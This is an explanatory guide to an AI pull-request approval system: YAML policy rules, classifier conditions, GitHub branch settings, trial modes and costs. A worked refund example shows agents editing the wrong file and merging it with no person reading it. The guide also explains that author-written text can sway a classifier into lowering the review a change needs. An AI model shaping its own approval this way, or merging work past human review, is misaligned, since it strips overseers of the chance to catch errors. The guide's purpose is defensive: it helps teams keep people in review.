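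Library updates are the most likely candidates for approval by Claude alone, but the two commentators disagree about them. Cornelißen thinks that approval by Claude may suit dependency updates, documentation and typing errors, and would keep a person for login, payment and infrastructure code. Mawer wants someone other than the author to approve every change to dependencies. Mawer has the better case, because an update may change a single version number in the team's repository while bringing in thousands of new lines from elsewhere that don't appear in the diff. Because a change that looks trivial can have large effects, library updates are a poor choice for the first kind of change that no person sees.

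#### A change with commits from PR Steward

Anthropic's launch post doesn't explain how PR Steward's commits affect the author's seat. Suppose a developer opens a documentation pull request and fills its one seat. An hour later a check fails, and PR Steward pushes a commit that fixes it. PR Steward isn't a person and can't fill a seat, but the developer's seat is already full. If it stays full, the policy accepts the agent's code even if the developer never saw it.

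With two seats, the timing of the colleague's approval also matters. If the colleague approves the billing change and PR Steward later rewrites part of it, GitHub can dismiss the approval as out of date, provided the team has turned that setting on. Since 2023, GitHub has also dismissed approvals under this setting when the merge base changes. The merge base is the last version the branch shares with the branch it will merge into, and PR Steward can change it just by bringing the pull request up to date. The colleague may then have to approve again even though nobody has touched the billing code, which is inconvenient but safer than letting an old approval stand for new code.

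Requiring approval from a person who isn't an author prevents the developer from satisfying the policy alone, whoever wrote the later commits. But the rule doesn't exclude people who shape a change without writing any of it. A reviewer who pushes a correction to the branch by hand probably becomes an author of the change and can't give the required approval. If the reviewer instead writes `@claude` and describes the same correction in a comment, PR Steward makes the commit, so the reviewer can probably still approve the result as someone who isn't an author.

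## What a rule can take into account: facts and a model's judgment

A rule that specifies only a path applies to every change to the files there, whether the change corrects a comment in the login code or removes a password check. A team can add a condition to make the rule apply to only some of those changes.

Conditions can use two kinds of information. A fact is a property of the pull request that software can look up or count, such as the number of lines changed. A classifier is a model's answer to a fixed question about the change, such as how risky it is.

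### Facts

Mawer gives the names of three facts:

- `pr/diff_lines` is the number of changed lines.
- `pr/authors` identifies the pull request's authors.
- `pr/base` is the branch that the pull request would merge into.

A team could require another colleague for long changes and a person for anything a bot proposes. The target branch is of limited use because Claude Approvals usually checks only pull requests into the default branch. ryanvale mentions an exception for pull requests that edit the policy or a classifier's definition.

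A fact such as a line count can be computed without a model and is always the same for a given version of a pull request. Developers can work out for themselves whether a size limit applies to their change, and colleagues can settle a disagreement by recounting.

Facts such as a change's length only stand in for what the team cares about. A team limits length because long changes tend to contain more mistakes and are harder to read, but a short change can do just as much damage. A developer can also split a long change into two that each fall under the limit, although this often makes the change easier to review.

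### Classifiers

One classifier, Code Review, comes with the product. A condition can use its result, which Mawer writes as `claude/code_review = pass`. The check that Code Review posts on GitHub always ends as neutral, so "pass" must mean something other than that check's status, presumably something based on the findings and their severity.

Under `advisory`, the same name only keeps automatic reviews running. According to ryanvale, these reviews follow the repository's existing Code Review settings unless the rule specifies a review level. If a condition uses the result, the policy can start a paid review when the pull request opens and again after every push. This costs more but makes the result more likely to describe the code about to merge.

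Teams can also write their own classifiers, which Anthropic's launch post says use natural language. The definitions go in the repository's `.claude/classifiers/` folder. Editing a classifier's question can change what a pull request needs as much as editing a rule can, so Claude Approvals requires a person to approve changes to this folder. ryanvale notes that this person can be the author.

The wording of a team's question affects how much the model has to decide. If the question is "Is this change risky?", the model must decide what counts as a risk and how much risk is too much. "Does this change affect who can log in?" is narrower, and a colleague can check the answer by reading the code. It doesn't cover other dangers, though, so a team that prefers narrow questions will need several.

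### Conditions in a rule

The two rules below come from the imaginary company whose policy lets Claude approve changes to the help pages with one seat. The company keeps test data in a folder named `fixtures`.

```yaml
  - purpose: "Long changes to the help pages need a colleague."
    paths: ["docs/**"]
    if: pr/diff_lines > 200
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
  - purpose: "Claude may approve test data after a clean review."
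    paths: ["fixtures/**"]
    if: claude/code_review = pass
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
```

These rules are a sketch. The second rule's comparison follows Mawer's example, and the first rule adapts it with a "greater than" sign, so a team should check the notation against Anthropic's policy reference before copying it.

The first rule uses a fact, the size of the change, to make the policy stricter. If a developer changes three lines of a help page, only the company's original documentation rule applies, and Claude may approve. If the developer changes 300 lines, both rules apply. The strictest verdict takes precedence, so Claude only comments and a colleague has to approve.

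The second rule depends on a classifier and makes the policy more lenient. When the review passes, Claude may approve, and the author fills the only seat. When the review doesn't pass, the rule no longer applies, so for test data that no other rule covers, Claude can't approve and no colleague is required. To require a colleague in that case, the company needs a two-seat rule that applies only when the review has not passed. An unconditional two-seat rule would cancel out the lenient one even after a clean review.

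### Why tests need their own required check

Conditions can't use CI results, so a team can't write a rule that lets Claude approve a change once its tests pass, or one that adds a reviewer when they fail. Anthropic advises keeping CI as a separate required check in GitHub.

If the team doesn't do this, its policy can allow a change that fails its tests, and the change may merge anyway. Suppose a developer edits a help page and accidentally breaks the program that builds the documentation. Claude approves the change because the policy allows it, and CI fails a few minutes later. GitHub can still merge the broken page if auto-merge is on and the failed check isn't required. If the check is required, GitHub blocks the merge despite Claude's approval.

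A passing Code Review can't substitute for passing tests, because the model examines the code, whereas a test runs it. A team could use a custom classifier to check whether a change includes new tests, but not whether those tests pass.

Because the approval policy is separate from the tests, a team can rewrite the whole policy without weakening its tests, and a wrong answer from a classifier can't turn a failed test into a passed one. The drawback is that some of the best evidence about a change can't be used in the policy to determine who should read it.

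### A three-line change to the login code

Suppose a website lets a user in if the password is correct and the account is active. A developer tidies up the three lines that check this and accidentally writes "or" instead of "and". Anyone can now get into any active account with the wrong password.

One policy might let Claude approve changes of fewer than 50 lines, with one seat. A three-line change qualifies, so the developer fills the seat, Claude may approve the change, and no colleague has to look at it. The result is the same every time, and someone reading the policy file could have predicted it.

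If the size limit is replaced with a classifier that assesses whether a change is low risk, a capable model has a good chance of detecting that the new lines affect who can log in, and perhaps of detecting the error itself. If it classifies the change as not low risk, Claude can't approve it under this rule, and a companion rule can require a colleague's approval. But the model may also mistake the change for the tidying-up that the developer intended, and nobody can tell from the policy which result it will give.

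Size and risk also come apart in other changes. The last column of this table assumes that the model judges each change correctly.

| Change | Fewer than 50 lines? | Low risk? |
|---|---|---|
| "And" becomes "or" in three lines of the login check | Yes | No |
| A spelling correction in a comment in the login code | Yes | Yes |
| A new product name on 200 lines of the help pages | No | Yes |

The size limit would mishandle the first and third changes, letting the dangerous one through and sending the harmless one to a colleague. A classifier could get all three right, which is the reason to use one.

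For the login code, a team can write a rule that matches the folder and requires a colleague to approve every change to it, including the spelling correction. This occasionally wastes a minute of someone's time, but it doesn't depend on the length of the change or on a model's judgment of it. A test that tries to log in with a wrong password would also catch this bug, provided the team has made the test a required check.

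### Anthropic's warning about classifiers

Mawer reports Anthropic's warning that text written by a pull request's author can influence a classifier's answer and so reduce the approval the change needs. For paths that matter, Anthropic advises requiring a person "in a rule that reads no classifier".

Such a rule for the login code could use the wording that Cornelißen gives for requiring someone other than the author:

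```yaml
  - purpose: "A colleague reads every change to the login code."
    paths: ["login/**"]
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
```

The rule has no `if` field, so it applies regardless of any classifier's output. The team should still check that no `override` elsewhere in the policy lowers the requirement.

### Mawer's principle

Mawer goes further than Anthropic and thinks classifiers may add reviewers to a change but should never remove them, on any path. He accepts that Claude can approve changes on a few low-risk paths, as long as the rules that allow this rely on facts.

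He starts from the warning that an author's text can influence a classifier. His argument also holds when the author is honest, because a model can misjudge a change on its own. Any system that sorts cases into two groups will make some errors. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a comparison of six models that looked for errors in 100 logs from an AI agent for apartment rentals. Each model gave a log a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turned the score into a yes or no. A lower threshold catches more errors but can also raise more false alarms. Only three of the models could catch at least 80% of the known errors while keeping at least 80% of their alarms correct. The same trade-off applies to Claude Approvals, but these percentages don't, because the task wasn't code review and none of the six was a Claude model.

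Mawer's next premise is that an author with write access fills a seat, so reducing two seats to one removes the only other person. He objects in particular to the first starter policy in Anthropic's setup instructions, which lets Claude approve and requires only one seat whenever Code Review passes. A single answer from a model can therefore determine whether any colleague sees the change.

He also points out that Anthropic's built-in protection covers only a short list of files. For other files, only the team's own rules can prevent a wrong answer from leading to a merge. This premise supports a general ban less strongly than the others do, because a team can protect more files by writing more rules.

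The last premise, on which the argument depends most, is that a classifier's two kinds of error have different consequences. If a model wrongly classifies a change as affecting the login code and the policy adds the security team, the result is "a little extra review". But if it wrongly classifies a change as routine and the policy drops the reviewer, a bug may reach users. Saha makes a similar point about cancer screening, which may accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

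The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate, though. A security team that gets ten harmless changes for every dangerous one may start approving changes without reading them closely, and extra reviewers don't help once they stop taking requests seriously.

#### Adding or removing depends on the starting point

The principle is hard to apply because the same policy can be written as adding a reviewer or as removing one. One team requires one colleague for every change and adds a second if a classifier answers "risky". Another requires two colleagues and drops one if the classifier answers "not risky". Both policies require two colleagues for changes classified as risky and one for the rest. If the classifier wrongly answers "not risky", both require only one colleague for a risky change.

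The wording matters only if the classifier gives no answer, for example because it crashes. The first team's extra requirement might then not apply, while the second team would still require two colleagues. A team that uses a classifier to add reviewers therefore needs to know what Claude Approvals does when an answer is missing.

The principle is more useful when applied to the worst case. The team supposes that every classifier gives its most lenient answer to a dangerous change, then checks who the policy still requires to approve it. If the team would accept that level of review without any classifiers, then the classifiers can only add protection. In this worst case, one colleague would still read the change at both teams above, but under the starter policy nobody except the author would have to.

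### The case for letting classifiers remove reviewers

If a model's judgment can never lower a requirement, a team can exempt from human review only the changes that paths and facts identify as routine. These include changes to the help pages and perhaps to test data, but not a clearer error message or a renamed variable in the main code, because dangerous changes occur in the same folders and are often the same length. Many routine changes can't be identified by paths and facts, and recognising them requires a person or model that understands the code.

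In an invented example, a team makes 1,000 changes in a month, 50 of which are risky. Paths and facts identify 300 of the other 950 as routine. The team also has a classifier, which flags 40 of the risky changes and misses the other 10. It also flags 10 harmless changes.

| Policy | Changes a colleague reads | Risky changes no colleague reads |
|---|---|---|
| Only paths and facts can remove the reviewer | 700 | 0 |
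| The classifier can remove the reviewer | 50 | 10 |

If each change takes ten minutes to read, the first policy requires about 117 hours of reading and the second about eight. In the extra 109 hours, people review ten more risky changes. That may be worthwhile if those changes could expose customers' passwords, and hard to justify if they could only misplace a button. The zero in the table also makes the first policy look better than it is, since people who read 700 changes in a month won't catch every bug in them.

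The Claude Code team has chosen to rely on a model's judgment. According to Wang, the team aims to use as little human review time as it can without causing more reverts or incidents. Under this approach, human review has to be justified by its results, whereas Mawer treats it as the default and waives it only on the basis of facts.

Companies outside Anthropic also report good results from AI approval. Bates writes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, a marketing software company, had no production incidents from 500 pull requests that an AI approved. The time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Merging is much faster, but 500 changes are too few to rule out rare failures. If one in 200 such changes caused an incident, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 500.

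Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites a figure from Intercom, a customer service software company, which automatically approves more than 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. This shows that the practice has moved beyond small trials. It doesn't settle the dispute with Mawer, because the figure doesn't show how many of those changes a path or a size limit could have identified and how many needed a model's judgment. If a path or a size limit could have identified most of them, Intercom could have followed his principle and still approved most of them automatically.

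Anthropic's advice falls between the two positions. A person reviews changes to important paths whatever the classifier's output, and the team is free to use classifiers elsewhere. In the long term this is better than a complete ban, provided the team knows how often its classifier misses a risky change and has defined important paths broadly. A team that has just written its first classifier doesn't yet know the classifier's miss rate, so Mawer's principle is a safer starting point.

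His principle also has fewer drawbacks if a team organises its code to suit it. For example, if developers often correct error messages, the team can move the messages out of the main code into their own folder. A path rule can then let Claude approve those corrections without relying on a model to judge whether they are routine.

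## From the policy's decision to a merge on GitHub

A verdict in the policy file has no effect until Claude Approvals reports it on the pull request. Some of what it posts can block a merge or help one go through, and some is only for people to read.

### The check, the comment and the approving review

Anthropic's documentation describes three things that Claude Approvals can post: a check, a comment and an approving review.

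The check, named "Claude Approvals", appears next to the CI results and concerns who still has to approve the code. It is easy to confuse with the reviewing agent's check for bugs, which Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* calls "Claude Code Review".

The check's title gives the current status, such as "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". "Human review" means that a person must fill the open seat, so another AI review won't help. "Any person" means that the policy doesn't reserve the seat for a particular group. "(1/2)" means that one of the two seats is filled, possibly by the author. A developer who sees this title should ask for a review from any colleague who can approve.

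ryanvale writes that the check title "Withheld" means Claude Approvals isn't letting the check pass for now, and the check's summary explains why. The check also fails if the policy file on the default branch is unusable, and keeps failing until someone repairs it.

The comment gives the reasons for the decision. No GitHub rule depends on it, but it helps developers see why a small change needs a colleague's approval and helps teams investigate a bad merge later. *Anthropic's Claude Ship Can Now Approve Pull Requests* (KBY News Desk, 2026) advises teams to log every approval decision, and these comments are a natural place to start.

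The approving review comes from an account named `claude[bot]`, according to Mawer.

| What Claude posts | What it records | Effect on a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Whether the pull request meets the policy and, if not, what is missing | Can block it, if the team has made the check required |
| Comment | The reasons for the decision | None |
| Approving review | Claude's approval under the policy | Can supply an approval that a branch rule requires |

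The check can pass without Claude's approval. For example, if a billing change needs only two people and both seats are filled, the check passes, but Claude doesn't post an approving review because the billing rule doesn't allow one.

### How these entries meet GitHub's own rules

#### The check

The Claude Approvals check blocks a merge only if the team makes it a required check on GitHub. Otherwise, a developer can merge a pull request that meets the other branch rules even if its title still shows an empty seat.

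When a team makes the Claude Approvals check required, GitHub lets it specify which app the check must come from. *Prepare repository rules*, a setup guide for the open-source approval tool Extra CODEOWNERS, uses this setting for that tool's own check. Choosing Claude's app prevents another program from satisfying the rule by posting a check with the same name. The team should also limit the requirement to the default branch, because pull requests into other branches usually get no Claude Approvals check and GitHub would keep waiting for one.

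#### The approving review

Anthropic says that Claude's approving review can satisfy a branch rule, but *Prepare repository rules* warns that GitHub's public documentation doesn't promise that an outside app's review will count. Anthropic presumably knows how its product behaves, but the result depends on GitHub's software. A team can check in a few minutes by opening a trivial pull request that Claude is allowed to approve and seeing whether GitHub still asks for an approval after Claude's review.

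If Claude's approval counts, the number of colleagues who must approve depends on both the policy and the branch rule. The table assumes the author has write access and uses the imaginary company's two rules (one seat and Claude's approval for help pages, two seats and only a comment from Claude for billing code).

| Approvals that GitHub requires | Colleagues for a help page | Colleagues for billing code, Claude Approvals required | Colleagues for billing code, Claude Approvals not required |
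|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the middle row, making the check required doesn't change how many colleagues must approve. Claude can't approve billing code, so GitHub's own rule already requires the author to get a colleague's approval. The required check matters if GitHub requires no approvals, if the policy requires more people than GitHub does, or if only certain people may give one of the required approvals.

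The last row shows why requiring more approvals on GitHub is a clumsy way to keep people involved. GitHub applies the number to the whole branch, while the policy can set a different number for each folder. If a team raises its branch rule from one approval to two so that Claude can't be the only approver of a help page, every billing change will also need approval from two colleagues.

#### Code owners and tests

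CODEOWNERS approval is a separate, optional requirement, as GitHub's *About code owners* explains. Extra CODEOWNERS's *Native CODEOWNERS* distinguishes having enough approvals on the pull request overall from having an eligible owner approve each owned path. Claude's approval can count toward the number of approvals, but it shouldn't satisfy the ownership rule, because CODEOWNERS lists people and teams.

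GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a newer rule that lets an organisation require a set number of reviews from a named team for certain files. A ruleset is a set of rules that can cover one repository or a whole company. The announcement shows a rule requiring two approvals from one team for changes to GitHub workflow files, which control what runs automatically in a repository.

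This rule and CODEOWNERS both let a team require a person's approval without relying on the approval policy. If someone loosens the policy by mistake, GitHub will still require the named team's approval. However, GitHub requires it for every change to those files, even small ones.

CI also remains separate, so only a required CI check makes GitHub wait for tests that are still running.

### Who performs the merge

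Anthropic says in its launch post that Claude Ship can "decide what's ready to merge", but a person with write access still merges the change, or GitHub does so through auto-merge or a merge queue.

A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026), compares the `/ship` command to a hired driver who brings the car to the garage door but has no say in whether the door opens. The comparison works for a team whose members merge by hand, although they may not read the code first. But with auto-merge on, GitHub merges the pull request as soon as the last requirement is met, and that requirement may be Claude's approval.

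### New commits after an approval

When someone pushes a new commit to a pull request, any required check has to pass again because a check belongs to a particular commit. An approval can stay in place while the code changes because it belongs to the pull request.

Teams can prevent this by having GitHub dismiss stale approvals when a commit changes the code, as described in GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says that a new commit dismisses an approval from Copilot, GitHub's own AI reviewer, "just like a human review". Claude's approval is also a review on GitHub, so the setting should apply to it too.

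Claude Approvals can evaluate the new version and approve again within minutes, but a colleague has to come back to the pull request. If PR Steward pushes three small fixes after a colleague has approved, the colleague may have to approve three more times. It is therefore better to ask for a human review after the checks pass and the fixes have stopped. Updates from the default branch cause less trouble, because GitHub usually keeps approvals when an update brings in no new changes.

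If the team doesn't dismiss stale approvals, Claude's old approval can count toward later commits that Claude didn't approve. Suppose a developer opens a pull request that changes only a help page, and Claude approves it. The developer then adds a commit that changes billing code. The new Claude Approvals check waits for a second person, but the earlier approval may still be on the pull request. If GitHub requires one approval and the team hasn't made the check required, the billing change can merge without a colleague's approval. Either dismissing stale approvals or requiring the check prevents this. A team relying on Claude to withdraw its own approval should first test whether it does.

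GitHub also has a stricter setting that requires a second contributor to review every push. If PR Steward made the last push, and both it and Claude Approvals act through Claude's GitHub app, GitHub may treat them as one contributor and refuse to count Claude's approval. The pull request's author can't approve either, so a colleague would have to. This would suit teams that want a person to look at an agent's fixes, but it is another behaviour to test before relying on it.

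### One pull request from opening to merge

The imaginary company's documentation rule doesn't yet make Claude wait for Code Review, so the company adds a condition to it:

```yaml
    if: claude/code_review = pass
```

On GitHub, the company requires one approval and two checks: Claude Approvals and a CI job that builds the help pages. It dismisses stale approvals and allows auto-merge. PR Steward starts automatically. In REVIEW.md, the company also classifies a help page that contradicts the code as an Important finding.

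A developer now rewrites the help page about refunds. Under the new text, customers have 30 days to request a refund, but the billing code accepts requests for only 14. The times below are invented, with each review taking 20 minutes.

1. At 10:00, the developer opens the pull request, turns on auto-merge and starts another task. CI builds the help pages successfully. GitHub doesn't merge because the pull request has no approval.
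2. Claude Approvals reads the policy. There is no review result yet, so the documentation rule doesn't apply and Claude can't approve.
3. At 10:20, Code Review posts an Important finding: the page promises 30 days, but the code allows 14.
4. At 10:25, PR Steward pushes a commit that changes "30" to "14". CI builds the pages again.
5. At 10:45, Code Review finishes a second review and finds no contradiction.
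6. The documentation rule now applies. The developer already fills its only seat, so the Claude Approvals check passes, and Claude posts an approving review.
7. GitHub has the approval and both required checks, so it merges the pull request.

Every agent did what the company asked of it, and the page now matches the code. But the developer last looked at the page at 10:00, when it still showed 30 days, and no person has read the sentence that customers will see.

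The sentence may also be wrong. Code Review detected that the page and the code disagreed, but neither file showed which number the company had promised its customers. If the terms of sale give them 30 days, PR Steward corrected the wrong file. The second review didn't catch this because the page and the code now agreed. A colleague who answers customers' questions about refunds might have noticed immediately.

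### The same pull request with a billing change

In another version of the story, the developer reads the finding at 10:20, checks the terms of sale and tells PR Steward to leave the page alone. The developer then changes the limit in the billing code from 14 days to 30. The pull request now contains a help page and one line of billing code.

The second review finds no problems, so the documentation rule would let Claude approve, but the stricter billing rule now applies too. The check's title is "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)", and Claude posts the reasons in a comment without approving. Auto-merge is still on, but the pull request can't merge because the required Claude Approvals check hasn't passed and GitHub has no approving review.

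A colleague from the documentation team then approves, which fills the second seat and gives GitHub the approval it requires. If there are no other rules, the pull request merges.

If the company also lists the payments team as the owner of the `billing` folder and requires a code owner's approval, the pull request still can't merge. The documentation colleague counts as "any person" under the policy but doesn't own the billing code, so someone from the payments team must also approve. The developer could have saved time by asking that person first, because one approval from the payments team would have satisfied the policy, the branch rule and the ownership rule.

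The merge may also depend on tests. The payments team may have a test that checks that the program refuses a refund request on day 20. With the new limit, the program accepts the request, and the test fails. If this test is part of a required check, GitHub blocks the merge until someone updates the test, even if everyone has approved. PR Steward might update it by itself, and the new commit would then dismiss the colleagues' approvals.

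### Merges without human review

Anthropic warns that a pull request can merge even if only its author has looked at it, and advises teams to check their policy and GitHub rules for several cases where this can happen. The table lists each case, the setting that causes it, and a setting that prevents it. The last row comes from Mawer's account of Anthropic's page on GitHub rules.

| What happens | Setting responsible | Setting that prevents it |
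|---|---|---|
| The policy requires a colleague, but the change merges without one | Claude Approvals isn't a required check, or the policy is in observe mode | Enforce mode, with Claude Approvals as a required check |
| The author fills the only seat | `seats: 1` | `seats: 2`, or a seat that excludes authors |
| A bot's change merges without any person | `seats: 0` | `seats: 1`, which a bot can't fill |
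| Claude gives the only approval that GitHub requires | `claude: approves`, with a branch rule that requires one approval | `claude: comments`, or a GitHub rule that requires a named team |
| Claude approves code that nothing has reviewed | `claude: approves` without a condition | `if: claude/code_review = pass` |
| The author's text leads a classifier to an answer that lowers the requirement | A lenient rule that reads a classifier | A rule that requires a person and reads no classifier |

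The condition in the fifth row guarantees an AI review, not a human one. In the refund example, the company had this condition, and the wrong number still merged without a colleague's review. Cornelißen reports Anthropic's warning that the case is most serious when a team also uses auto-merge or a merge queue, because changes can then merge without anyone having read them.

An author can usually merge without a second person only if both the policy and GitHub's rules allow it. If the policy has `seats: 1` but Claude only comments, and a branch rule requires one approval, a colleague still has to approve. But if the policy has `seats: 2` and GitHub requires neither an approval nor the Claude Approvals check, the author can merge alone, because GitHub doesn't enforce the second seat.

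A team can check its settings as a whole by assuming the worst case, as it can when judging its classifiers. For a pull request that changes a billing file, the team would ask whether the author could merge it if every classifier were too lenient, Code Review found nothing and Claude approved wherever the policy allowed it. The team should repeat the check for a bot's pull request and for one whose last commit comes from PR Steward, since even the author may not have seen that version.

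If a person must always read certain code, it is safest to put that requirement in GitHub's own rules as well as in the policy. Even then, GitHub lets repository owners and administrators merge a pull request that has no approving review. *Prepare repository rules* recommends recording a repository's "bypass actors", the people and apps that can skip its rules, before changing anything. A team that wants its rules to apply to everyone has to keep this list short and check that no bot is on it.

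## Trying out, enforcing and protecting a policy

Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe mode, which reports a policy's decisions without enforcing them, because they can't learn everything the policy does in practice by reading its file, even carefully.

### Observe and enforce modes

In both modes, Claude Approvals posts a check and a comment with its reasons. In observe mode, the check's title starts with "(observe mode)", followed by what the policy would have required. According to ryanvale, the check usually ends as neutral in this mode, which GitHub accepts as passing.

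| | Observe mode | Enforce mode |
|---|---|---|
| Check's title | Starts with "(observe mode)" | Says what is still needed |
| Check's result when a person is missing | Usually neutral | Doesn't pass |
| Approving review from Claude | Never | Where the policy allows it |
| Automatic Code Reviews | Can stop | Can stop |
| Charges for running models | Possible | Possible |

In observe mode, only the title and comment show whether a change has all the approvals the policy requires. A colleague who looks only at the check's result could wrongly think the change has them all.

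Even in observe mode, the check can hold up a pull request if the team has made it required. ryanvale says that a pull request that edits the policy or a classifier may have to wait for a person, and that the check fails if the edit breaks the file.

The title describes the mode when the check ran, so a pull request opened before the team switched to enforce mode may show an old result until Claude Approvals evaluates it again.

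### Comparing the policy with human reviewers

Anthropic's product page advises teams to enforce the policy once its decisions match their reviewers', and to require the check in GitHub. Cornelißen suggests first running the policy against real pull requests for a few weeks.

The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of whether the policy matches reviewers' judgment. Suppose that during a trial, the policy would have let Claude approve 120 pull requests without a colleague. Colleagues accept 114 of them and ask for changes to the other six. The policy agrees with the reviewers on 95% of these pull requests, but the team learns most from the six disagreements. If colleagues only wanted clearer wording, the team may decide it can do without their review. If one of the six would have exposed customers' data, the rule that allowed it is too permissive.

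Agreement on the other 114 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a colleague who barely read a change will also have approved it. During the trial, reviewers can see Claude's comment, which may influence them. A team can avoid this influence by applying its rules to pull requests that colleagues reviewed before the policy existed. This doesn't require a model if the rules use only paths and facts.

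ryanvale proposes a small trial, which he has not yet run himself. The team picks one test repository, leaves its existing approval rules and CI alone, and writes down what it expects before opening each pull request. One pull request changes ordinary code and another changes the policy or a classifier. For each, the team records the version of the policy, the latest commit, and which checks and reviews ran.

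It is safest to make the check required before switching to enforce mode, while the policy is in observe mode and the check seldom blocks anything. That way, the policy's requirements for extra people take effect at the same time as Claude's approvals. A cautious team can also begin enforcement with rules that only let Claude comment, and allow approvals later.

### How a trial can stop automatic reviews

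Adding a policy, even in observe mode, can change which pull requests Code Review reads. According to ryanvale, if the policy covers every file that a pull request changes, automatic reviews usually stop unless a matching rule names `claude/code_review`.

Suppose the imaginary company has set Code Review to run after every push. It then merges a policy with a rule for the help pages that doesn't mention Code Review. The next pull request that changes only help pages gets no automatic review, even though nobody has changed the review settings. A pull request that also changes a file outside the policy's coverage should still get one, so a team that checks only that pull request may conclude nothing has changed.

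To keep the reviews, the company needs the line `advisory: [claude/code_review]` in a rule that has a verdict and matches the files in question. A single occurrence of the line may not cover every file, so the team should also confirm that a review has run on each kind of change.

A trial without the line would also make the comparison with human reviewers less useful, because reviewers who had relied on Code Review's findings would no longer have them and might miss bugs they would otherwise have caught.

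### Costs and launch credits

Anthropic charges for Claude Ship by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. According to Cornelißen, the charges go to the organisation's usage credits and are separate from what its subscription includes. KBY News Desk, citing the technology news site *The Register*, reports that observe mode can add to these charges when a policy calls classifiers or Code Review. A policy that uses only paths and facts should therefore cost little to try in observe mode.

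Reviews are likely to be the largest expense, especially if Code Review runs after every push. Augment Code, which sells its own AI coding tools, gives the example of a pull request with fifteen pushes, which would cost $225 to $375 at Anthropic's pre-launch prices. In the 400-pull-request trial, an average of three reviews per pull request would cost $18,000 to $30,000 in total, though a team that already used Code Review would have paid much of this anyway.

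Organisations can set a monthly spending limit for Code Review, which skips reviews once they reach the limit. If a rule lets Claude approve only after a passing review, Claude will probably stop approving under that rule until the limit resets or someone raises it. ryanvale warns that a spending limit for PR Steward doesn't cap the cost of Claude Approvals.

An organisation has to turn off Claude Ship itself to stop the charges. Returning to observe mode stops Claude's approvals, but classifiers may continue to run and cost money. Cornelißen reports that agents also keep running, and Anthropic keeps charging for them, after an organisation turns off its usage credits.

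To encourage trials, Anthropic is offering eligible Enterprise customers at least $10,000 in credits, which they must claim by 15 January 2027 and use within 30 days of claiming. According to Cornelißen, the amount depends on how many Claude Code seats the customer has (user licences, not the seats in a policy) and can reach $50,000. At the earlier review prices, $10,000 would pay for roughly 400 to 670 reviews. It makes sense to write the policy before claiming the credits, because the 30 days start then.

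### The starter policies

Anthropic's documentation includes policies that teams can copy, and they differ greatly in how much they let Claude do.

The example on the main documentation page is the strict one, with two seats for every file and no approvals by Claude. It starts in observe mode and keeps automatic reviews running. Many teams already have a GitHub rule that requires one approval, and for them this policy will mostly repeat that rule. It is useful for checking that reviews still run and seeing the costs, but it can't show whether Claude would approve the right changes. To test that, a team has to add a rule with `claude: approves` while still in observe mode.

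The setup instructions begin with the much more permissive policy that Mawer criticises, in which a change that passes Code Review needs nobody but its author.

Mawer measured what the permissive policy would allow on a real repository. Almost every change that edited an agent's instructions, a dependency or a CI workflow could have merged with only its author looking at it. These changes are often short but can have large effects. A new line in an agent's instructions can influence all the code the agent writes afterwards, and an edit to a workflow can remove a test that would have caught a bug.

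This result comes from one repository and measures what the policy permits, not how much harm it causes. Many of the changes may have been harmless, and a colleague might have approved the harmful ones too. But other repositories are likely to show something similar, because the policy treats these files like any others and the main thing that can stop such a change is a review that doesn't pass.

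Mawer thinks the product is a sound idea and that relieving people of approving typo fixes saves real time. But he objects to the permissive policy because it extends the same treatment to files that control how the team's software and agents work.

### Which files always need a person

Claude Approvals has a built-in list of files for which it always requires a person, whatever the team's rules allow. Mawer gives the list and names several important files that aren't on it:

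| File | What it controls | Always needs a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy files and `.claude/classifiers/` | Who must approve a change | Yes |
| `REVIEW.md` at the top level | What Code Review looks for | Yes |
| `CODEOWNERS` | Who is responsible for which files | Yes |
| `.gitmodules` and submodule pointers | Which version of another repository the project includes | Yes |
| `.gitattributes` | How Git handles and displays particular files | Yes |
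| Symlinks | Which other file or folder a path leads to | Yes |
| `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` | Instructions for coding agents | No |
| `.mcp.json` | Which outside tools an agent can connect to | No |
| `.github/` | CI workflows and other GitHub settings | No |

Several of the protected files can make a change look smaller than it is. A submodule is another repository placed inside the project, and a one-line change to its pointer can bring in as much unseen code as a library update. A setting in `.gitattributes` can make GitHub hide a file's changes until someone clicks to show them.

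Someone could loosen approvals by narrowing the definition of "Important" in `REVIEW.md`. The built-in list also partly addresses this risk, because Claude can't approve that edit by itself. However, the list only guarantees that a person is involved, and that person can be the author if the edit is to the policy or a classifier.

For the remaining files, Anthropic warns in its policy reference, "Don't rely on other files being protected." The `/ship` command is stricter, since the files it won't commit include `CLAUDE.md` and, as Osmani notes, everything in `.github/`. But if a developer commits a change to one of these files by hand, Claude Approvals can approve it if the policy allows it.

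### A policy with tiers

Mawer's alternative applies his principle about classifiers by sorting files by risk. Claude may approve changes only on a few low-risk paths, while code, dependencies, CI and agent instructions need approval from someone other than the author. For the imaginary company, a policy based on this advice could look like this:

```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude may approve changes to the help pages."
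    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "Someone else reads code and control files."
    paths:
      - "billing/**"
      - "login/**"
      - "package.json"
      - "package-lock.json"
      - ".github/**"
      - ".claude/**"
      - ".mcp.json"
      - "REVIEW.md"
      - "CLAUDE.md"
      - "**/CLAUDE.md"
      - "AGENTS.md"
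      - "**/AGENTS.md"
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

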